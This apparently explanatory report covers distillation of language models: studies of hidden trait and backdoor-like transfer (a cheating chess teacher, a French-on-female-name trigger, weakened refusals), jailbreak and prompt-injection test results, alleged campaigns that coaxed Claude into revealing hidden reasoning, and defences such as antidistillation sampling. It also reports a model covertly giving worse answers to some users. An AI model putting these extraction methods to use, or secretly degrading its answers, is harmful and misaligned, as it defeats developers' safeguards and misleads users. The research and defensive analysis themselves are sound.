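Because a square is never negative, training on the teacher's output for any prompt, even one about numbers, moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, no closer. This doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait. If the student started from a different base model, even the direction isn't guaranteed, because its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

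Later experiments support the claim that the base model matters, but their results conflict on whether the teacher and student must share one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small models a preference for an animal and trained students on numbers those models generated. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

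| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in points of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models happened more often than chance would explain, but it was usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none with larger models. It tested three animals in both directions between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, and no student's rate of naming the animal rose by more than 1.3 percentage points after training.

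When a trait does pass to the student, a few tokens seem to account for much of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would have chosen different next tokens. When researchers excluded those places from training, most of the transfer disappeared. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes developed a preference for something similar to what the teacher preferred, rather than the teacher's exact preference.

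In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher model can pass on more worrying traits than a fondness for owls to students that share its base. They altered one teacher so that it tried to cheat in every game against a chess engine, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with male names, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

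Both of those students received the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which is more than many paid services reveal. Plain text was enough to transfer a simpler skill, counting letters in a list of words. The student's accuracy rose from 27 to 60 percent after it trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. But plain text completely failed to transfer the skill of predicting a small random neural network's outputs.

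Weakened safeguards can pass in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed a teacher's refusals to different degrees, collected its answers to harmless prompts and trained copies of the same model on them. They then put 100 harmful requests to teacher and student, and defined a transfer ratio:

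τ = (student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (altered teacher's compliance − original teacher's compliance)

A ratio (τ) of 0 means that nothing transferred to the student, and 1 means that everything did. At the strongest setting for Qwen2.5-7B, τ was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61. With Llama 2, the student still complied with only 5 percent of harmful requests when its teacher complied with 45 percent. The student's compliance rose substantially only once the teacher's reached 94 percent, at which point τ was 0.25.

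These experiments are less concerning when a rival copies a safe AI, because the safe AI has no hidden misconduct to pass on and the rival will probably train its own base model. The concern is greater for a developer that distils its own models, since a flaw in one generation could reach the next through data that looks clean.

### Abilities that stay behind

A student model trained on another model's outputs can also fail to pick up abilities hidden in that model. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove an ability from a model, but it usually only stops the model from showing that ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. A little more training on Korean text restored it. They also trained a new student, starting from random weights,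 to match the suppressed model's outputs. The student learned English, but when it was then trained on Korean text, it learned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model had, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The results were similar but less consistent when they suppressed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction.

In one control experiment, the researchers trained the bilingual model to match, almost perfectly, the outputs of a model that had never learned Korean. It still relearned Korean quickly. Two models can therefore behave alike on every safety test a tester tries and still differ in which abilities a little more training would bring out.

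If student models learn only what their teachers show them, a developer can keep a dangerous ability from spreading by suppressing it before anyone copies the model. Lee and colleagues recommend roughly this for developers who distil their own models. It would work less well against outsiders, because the clean results came from students with random starting weights, whereas a copier starts with a base model that may have learned the dangerous material from the internet. The researchers also tried a less compute-intensive version on an existing model, Gemma 2 2B, by damaging its weights and then repairing them through distillation. The model resisted relearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity for longer, but lost nearly five points on a test of general knowledge.

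Refusals are also a much weaker form of suppression than the one Lee and colleagues used. Their suppressed model produced no competent Korean for the student to imitate, whereas a guarded chemistry model refuses certain questions but answers thousands of others using the same skill. The Korean result also suggests that a student may not pick up its teacher's good judgement about dangerous requests if the copier never sends any, because the student would have no examples of that judgement to imitate.

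### Safety tests of models said to be distilled

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses companies of copying US models. Governments and independent groups have tested several of those companies' own models. The earliest results were poor. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluated three DeepSeek models in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of them answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past safeguards, compared with 8 percent for US models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as leading US ones to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. DeepSeek's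 next generation did no better. In tests at the research group FAR.AI, described in *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100 percent of attempts, and a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a more mixed record. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and that no publicly available attack hijacked it. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

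None of this shows that distillation made the models less safe, because nobody has trained a version of GLM-5.2 without a teacher for comparison. The companies may have spent less on safety training, or may have different ideas about what a model should refuse. The test conditions also differed. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the US models with the filters that ordinary customers face, but ran the Chinese model from its published weights on CAISI's own computers. These tests fairly represent what an attacker would encounter, but they are a poor way to find out what a student model inherited from its teacher. US agencies accuse both DeepSeek and the developer of GLM-5.2 of distillation, so the differences between their models suggest that a developer's own choices matter a good deal.

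Testing a student against its own base model comes closer to isolating the effect of distillation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with their bases. The distilled models were 2.17 percent less accurate at identifying risky content but gave somewhat fewer harmful responses. R1's safeguards were weak, so these results provide little evidence about students of a well-guarded teacher.

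### Whether good conduct could pass too

A teacher model's careful reasoning and concern for the people affected may show even in its answers about chemistry homework, and a student model trained on those answers might pick up the habit. The best evidence for this comes from Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026). They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to avoid harming people when harm would help it reach a business objective, and another copy to accept the harm. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that both could answer correctly, with no harmful requests or refusals among them, and trained students of about 8 billion parameters on the answers. They then gave the students written business scenarios and counted how often each avoided the harmful option.

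| Student | Taught by the harm-accepting model | Taught by the unaltered model | Taught by the harm-avoiding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 28% | 45% | 52% |

Granite and its teacher come from different developers, so a shared base model can't explain this result as it did in the owl experiment. The signal was also hard to remove. The two teachers would have chosen differently at about 2 percent of the tokens. Ignoring those tokens closed well over half the gap for Granite but less than a third for Qwen2.5-7B, and having a third model paraphrase all the answers did not eliminate the gap either.

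The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more reluctant to pursue the business objective when only property was at stake, which looks more like general caution than better judgement. Their compliance with openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. The effect was weaker with a Mistral model as teacher, and Granite barely responded to it. When Tang and Yen later trained students to prefer safer answers over less safe ones, the students became more harm-averse and complied with fewer harmful requests. When they instead had the students imitate safety examples directly, compliance on HarmBench rose to 60 percent or more, so someone trying to make a copied model safe could make it less safe without noticing.

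Tang and Yen gave their teachers a single disposition using 22 short scenarios, which is far simpler than the alignment of a leading model. A more decisive experiment would need a leading developer, since only they have both a fully trained model and a "helpful-only" version that lacks its safety training. Researchers would send both versions the prompts a real copier would use, discard any refusals, and train a separate copy of an unrelated base model on each version's answers. A third copy would learn the same tasks without a teacher. All three would then undergo the same kind of reinforcement learning a real copier would use, until they were about equally capable. Researchers would need to test them on harmful requests from users and on long tasks in which a harmful shortcut would help the model succeed and nobody appears to be watching.

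If the first student still behaved better than the other two, copying a well-aligned model would transfer some of its alignment, and the first developer to build a safe system would help its imitators build safe ones. If all three behaved alike, every copier would have to redo the alignment work. Repeating the experiment with more capable teachers would show whether the effect grows or shrinks as capability increases. That trend matters more than the effect's current size, because Yudkowsky's argument is about teachers far more capable than any of these.

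## Large-scale copying of leading models in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, American AI companies and US officials have accused a growing number of Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission. Nearly all the evidence comes from the accusers' own records, which outsiders cannot check, and the Chinese government rejects the charges. Several independent analysts accept that copying happened but doubt that it explains most of China's progress.

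### The first accusations

The dispute began when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in 2024 that people apparently connected with DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. After the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Lambert in Interconnects, OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had manipulated the service into revealing reasoning traces that OpenAI normally hides. A year later, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and of using new, disguised methods to get past its defences, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026).

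Anthropic gave much more detail on February 23, 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies had allegedly gone through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. Anthropic linked the traffic to each company by its internet addresses, by data attached to the requests, and in some cases by what other firms had seen on their own services. Some of the data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity was still under way when Anthropic noticed it, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

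These records are good evidence of who sent the requests but weaker evidence of what the senders did with the answers, since a company's programmers might use Claude heavily for ordinary work. Some requests are hard to explain as ordinary work, though. The users of DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is useful for little except training another model.

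### The reports of September 2026

In June, Anthropic told US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* made the letter public. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven companies.

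| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |
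| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

All of these figures are minimums, and they cover different periods, so the companies are hard to compare. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. If Anthropic counted Alibaba's exchanges the same way in June and September, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after June 5. Either the copying sped up around the time Anthropic complained, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

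Much of the effort went into getting Claude's reasoning. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba trained its Qwen models on the results. Anthropic's service normally withholds Claude's original reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text of its reasoning.

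Both companies also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Anthropic says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If good prompts are as hard to find as Lambert says, this is attractive because customers supply realistic ones for free. Xiaomi reran its users' sessions through Claude for a similar purpose.

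SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic says SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor the training. If so, Anthropic had unusually direct evidence of what the data was for.

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory. It lists five of the seven companies Anthropic named, omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, and adds StepFun. The agencies say that the companies took outputs from GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

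Some of the advisory's details are flawed. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the copying period they give would still be too early. Their list of models that Moonshot copied also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may train on.

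Anthropic says that its safeguards "do not transfer" to the copies. In its own experiments, it says, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about either, which is similar to what Kaunismaa and colleagues found. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, which draws on dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers rather than the accusers' records, reports that the Chinese military and police use models built partly by distilling Western ones. These findings all concern what people might do with a copy. Neither Anthropic nor the three agencies have reported a copy pursuing aims of its own, so the episode provides almost no evidence that copies will be misaligned.

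### What the outputs would cost

Anthropic counts exchanges, which say little about money. For the Alibaba campaign, a rough conversion needs two assumptions:

- **Length.** Lambert guessed that the exchanges in Anthropic's February report averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, counting both directions. The Alibaba exchanges may have been shorter or longer.
- **Price.** The list price of Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, can stand in for the price of the Opus models that Alibaba used. If three quarters of the tokens were sent and one quarter received, the average is $16 per million.

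At the shorter length, the sum is:

151 million exchanges × 10,000 tokens = 1.51 trillion tokens

1.51 trillion tokens × $16 per million = about $24 million

At 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total comes to 3.8 trillion tokens and about $60 million. The actual cost was probably lower. The US agencies say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them, and Anthropic says that resellers used stolen payment cards. The assumed length of an exchange affects the estimate even more. The agencies' phrase for all six companies, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange, which would reduce Alibaba's total to $2.4 million.

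Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, estimates that training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. On these assumptions, Alibaba's copying would have cost somewhere between a small fraction of a training budget and all of a modest one. The copying would not have replaced that budget, because Alibaba still had to build its own base model. Toner (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but cannot reproduce a whole model.

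The total also seems too large to be all training data. Lambert's team trained Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens of example answers, and Lambert thought ten times as many would be reasonable. Even the lower estimate for Alibaba is about 75 times the Olmo figure. Much of the traffic was therefore probably for something else, such as filtering data, marking answers or writing code. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already copied. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the companies' models learned from Claude's outputs, though it does indicate how much the companies wanted them.

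The US agencies call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek copied. But at $16 per million tokens, another $5.6 million would buy 350 billion tokens, far more than the "billions" the agencies attribute to all six companies together. Their objection makes more sense if they mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce such data itself.

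### Denials and countercharges

The three companies in Anthropic's February report had not replied to requests for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the American claims in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying they lacked any evidence or legal backing. It argued that the very short interval between the release of leading American and Chinese models counted against the claims.

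The day after the US advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce repeated the denial at greater length and threatened countermeasures. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and accuses Washington of protecting a monopoly. The ministry can defend distillation in general and deny industrial-scale copying without contradicting itself, but neither claim addresses the fraudulent accounts, the most specific part of the American case.

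The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models. The US company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. But the American companies' position is also awkward, because developers trained leading models on text without asking most of the people who wrote it. Toner lists trillions of words scraped from the internet among the materials for these models. The legal differences matter to courts and trade negotiators, but much less to proliferation, because permission to use a text doesn't affect how much a model learns from it.

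The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic has long supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and its February report presented the copying as a further reason for them. Moonshot and the others also compete with Anthropic for customers, often at lower prices. But the accusations could also hurt Anthropic. Fortune (2026) asked what the Alibaba accusation meant for its upcoming share sale, and investors are unlikely to have welcomed the news that rivals were copying its main product.

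### How much the copying helped

None of the disclosures measures how much the copiers gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not precisely quantify them. In September, Anthropic added, without giving figures, that distillation in its own research had brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the copiers had taken.

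Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers followed American ones so closely. She thought several other factors were at least as important, including real innovation and other ways of obtaining American secrets. Lambert reached a similar view after Anthropic's February report. He thought the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but he did not consider them crucial. He called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, a judgement that now needs revising because Anthropic's later figure for DeepSeek is about 80 times as high.

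Much of the disagreement is about reinforcement learning. Klein said that distillation lets a rival extract the abilities this training produces. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that copied text mostly gives a model a starting point and the big improvements come from the model's own reinforcement learning. Its author is a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 supports Klein's view, but the student models had full access to R1's reasoning. For companies working from partly hidden outputs, the Zyphra researcher and Lambert are probably closer to the truth.

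The Zyphra researcher also thinks that Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write comparable training data, and that they copy mainly because it is cheaper and easier. If so, ending the copying would raise their costs without stopping them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* suggests that independent companies copy because they lack the data that large technology groups collect from their other businesses. This is sensible, but Alibaba is one of those large groups, and Anthropic accuses it of the biggest campaign.

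Benchmark scores offer a rough check on whether copying helped Chinese companies catch up. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger action against copying, tracks the best US and Chinese models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the copying they describe, and the lead grew while that copying was going on. The lead might have grown more without the copying, and earlier copying may have gone unreported. Still, if the Chinese companies' strategy was what closed the gap, the scores are hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of that strategy.

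Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, shows how hard it is to settle even one case. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop it, the Russian outlet The Insider reported in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of answers. This suggests that Claude's writing was in K3's training data, but it doesn't show which version of Claude wrote it or how much K3 learned from it. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that there was no evidence for the accusation, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

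Lambert, writing as natolambert, argued that Fable 5 probably came too late to have contributed to K3's training. Anthropic's September report fits his argument better than Kratsios's claim. It says that the great majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus models, and the only attempt it describes that targeted Fable was Zhipu's. The US agencies nevertheless repeated in September that Moonshot had taken "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

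In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and worse than Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. If K3 learned mainly from Opus models, it seems to have overtaken them, which it could not have done by imitation alone. If it learned from Fable, it fell somewhat short of its teacher, which is a more ordinary result.

The accusers and their critics mostly argue about the American lead, but the danger from proliferation depends on what the followers' models can do, however far ahead the leader is. If copying cuts the computing needed several-fold, as Epoch AI guesses, followers will reach any dangerous level of capability sooner, even if they never catch up. Given the events of 2025 and 2026, developers will very likely try to copy any stronger model whose outputs they can buy.

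## Keeping outputs from being used for training

In October 2024, OpenAI was still telling developers how to distill its best models through its own paid service, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now try to stop outsiders from distilling their models. They withhold the outputs that are most useful for training, look for customers who are copying their models, and forbid copying in their contracts. Researchers have also proposed altering a model's answers to make them worse training data, or marking them so that the seller can later prove copying.

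### Hiding the reasoning

The three companies no longer show customers a model's full reasoning trace. Customers get a summary at most, which makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic also sends the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software returns it with each new message so Claude can use it later in the conversation.

Copiers found ways to make Claude print the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one remedy, in which the service returns an error if anything earlier in the conversation has changed since Claude produced the reasoning. The rule covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on four other models. It also affects honest developers, who may have to rework the many programs that shorten long conversations or change the model's tools partway through. They can drop the encrypted reasoning instead,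 but without it Claude may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test of similar protections. Automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt, and adapted their attempts to its defences. They succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If nothing else stopped the attackers, half a million attempts at the lower rate would still yield about a thousand traces, as many as s1 trained on.

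Hiding a model's reasoning may do little to stop others from copying it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) started student models from the summaries and final answers that customers can see, then trained them with reinforcement learning. They first used an open teacher, whose full traces were available for comparison, and these students did about as well as students that had started from the full traces. The approach also worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. The students were small and the tasks were mathematical, so this is only indirect evidence about copying by a large company. But a large company would certainly use reinforcement learning, which earlier tests of these defences had left out.

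### Finding copiers among the customers

Another option is to verify customers' identities. In February 2026, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that copiers had exploited most. Honest applicants also have to supply more proof of who they are. Verification identifies only the account holder, though, and many copiers buy access from resellers.

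Sellers also watch for unusual traffic. A request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full looks harmless on its own, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions carrying the workload of a whole enterprise. A legitimate start-up whose product has just become popular could also fit both descriptions.

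A seller who suspects copying can close the account, switch it to a weaker model, or secretly make the answers worse. Anthropic secretly made some answers worse when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, but reports differ on what triggered this. WinBuzzer (2026) cites suspected distillation, while Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* cites requests for help with training leading language models. The second explanation fits better with Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in which the company promised to tell users whenever a distillation request went to a weaker model.

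Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. Lambert, quoted in Understanding AI, called a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less capable without telling its user. Anthropic apologised within days and began openly passing such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The company accepted that Fable might refuse more queries as a result, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails*. When the switch is visible, someone trying to copy the model can also see which requests the filter catches.

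Three months later, the three US agencies advised companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers, which is close to what Anthropic had just apologised for. This might waste a copier's money for a while, but the agencies say that Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect for signs of such countermeasures. Honest customers whom the filter flags by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it.

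Copiers also spread their requests over several companies, so no single company sees the whole campaign. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies want resellers of model access to do the same. Sharing makes a scattered campaign easier to recognise, but it doesn't address providers that don't take part, and it gives more organisations, some of them competitors, information about how people use a service.

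All these checks can miss resold conversation logs. SenseTime, for example, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The person who had the conversation may be a genuine customer with a real task, which leaves nothing suspicious to find, and the AI company can't control text it has already delivered. On four of Anthropic's models, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it. This closes part of the gap, but anyone who buys the log can still read the answers.

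A developer can also sell to fewer customers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to selected customers, so it can vet each one and has far less traffic to watch, but everyone else goes without. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz predicted in April 2026 that only the companies that make the most powerful models would eventually have access to them, while everyone else got smaller, distilled versions. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, which reports the prediction, notes that Casado sits on the board of Cursor, a customer and competitor of Anthropic. Other customers suspect that Anthropic's restrictions are partly meant to favour its own products. Even with a small customer list, one careless customer could undermine the restrictions by reselling the outputs or training on them.

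### What the 99 percent figure measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says "early evidence" suggests that the amount of data copiers harvest from Claude has dropped by around 90 to 99 percent. Newspapers reported this in October 2026 as a fall in copying of up to 99 percent. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic counted the reasoning tokens that copiers extracted and found 10 to 100 times fewer than before.

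Anthropic credits its limits on moving encrypted reasoning, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and faster bans, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began. Since September 24 it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive. The company says the classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1 percent of innocent requests, which could still mean up to a thousand in every million. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that honest customers can be charged for wrongly blocked requests.

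The policy has cost Anthropic money too. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports, citing the same blog post, that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. At the average price of $16 per million tokens assumed earlier for Alibaba's copying, each trillion would be worth $16 million.

The figure is Anthropic's own count on its platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that no independent audit supports it and that the copiers may have moved to other providers. The count also leaves out final answers, summaries, and any extraction Anthropic didn't recognise. If Javaheri and colleagues are right about how much a student model can learn from visible outputs, extracted reasoning could fall by 99 percent while what the copiers' models learn falls much less.

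Even a large percentage cut can leave a useful amount of data. If Alibaba had collected 1.5 trillion tokens, the earlier estimate based on longer exchanges, a 99 percent cut would leave 15 billion. DeepSeek's student models needed only about 4 billion to learn from R1. On the low estimate of 150 billion tokens, a 90 percent cut would also leave 15 billion, but a 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 billion, which might seriously hinder training. These totals are only a rough guide because they include ordinary answers as well as reasoning. Anthropic admits that it does not know how long its defences will hold against new techniques.

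### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) proposes leaving the teacher model's reasoning visible but choosing its words so that student models learn poorly from it. At most points in an answer, several next tokens would be acceptable, and the method shifts the teacher's choice towards those that would most harm the performance of a student trained on them.

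The seller doesn't know what model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly the proxy does at it.
2. Compute *g* = ∇ℓ(θ), where θ is the proxy's weights. This is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the proxy worse fastest.
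3. Save a second copy of the proxy with the weights θ + ε*g*, where ε is a very small number. This copy is slightly worse at mathematics.
4. Before each token of an answer, run both copies and compute a score for every possible next token *y*:

Δ(*y*) = [log *p*(*y*; θ + ε*g*) − log *p*(*y*; θ)] / ε

5. Draw the next token from the adjusted probabilities

*P*(*y*) = (1/*Z*) exp(log *p*ₜ(*y*)/τ + λΔ(*y*))

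Here *p*ₜ(*y*) is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The seller sets the strength of the defence with λ, and at λ = 0 the teacher generates text as usual.

The score works because of a symmetry. If a student like the proxy trains on the token *y*, one small step moves its weights by η∇log *p*(*y*), where η is the step size. That changes its loss on the protected skill by about

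η *g* · ∇log *p*(*y*)

and Δ(*y*) is approximately the same product without η, because it measures how quickly log *p*(*y*) rises as the weights move along *g*. So if the damaged copy gives a token more probability than the undamaged copy does, learning to write that token would damage the student in the same way. The seller gets the scores for the whole vocabulary from two runs of a small model, with no need to try a training step on each token.

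In the earlier sunset example, the teacher gave "red" a probability of 0.70, "orange" 0.25 and "green" 0.05. Suppose that τ is 1 and that λΔ is −0.5 for "red", 0 for "orange" and +1 for "green". The adjusted probabilities are then 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17. A student would see "green" far too often, but about one customer in six would also get "green" as the answer.

Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy and a Llama student about the size of the proxy. The teacher could still solve 70 percent of mathematics problems while a student trained on its answers did worse than it would have without that training. Raising the temperature, a cruder way of spoiling the text, harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 percent. The proxy and student came from different model families, so the seller would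 not need to guess exactly which model the copier uses.

The drop in accuracy understates what customers would lose, however. When the teacher's accuracy is 82 percent, a sample solution to a problem about savings is readable, apart from calling the saver "Stingy Betty" for no reason. At 71 percent, roughly the level of the main result, a solution about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" and declines to help with painting charges before reaching the right answer. At 28 percent, most of the text is gibberish. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences must check whether the reasoning is fluent and usable, as well as whether the final answer is correct.

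Later tests confirmed the effect but also showed how easily a copier could undo it. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percent lowered the student's by about 40 percent. Javaheri and colleagues then trained half-billion-parameter Qwen students on answers from teachers that the method had made 10, 30 and 86 percent less accurate, and followed this with reinforcement learning. Just after distillation, the students did worse than one trained on unaltered answers. After reinforcement learning, the students of the two less damaged teachers almost matched it, and they beat a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The harm lasted only with the 86 percent loss, which left the teacher itself very bad. The researchers think even a 10 percent loss would be too much for a commercial service.

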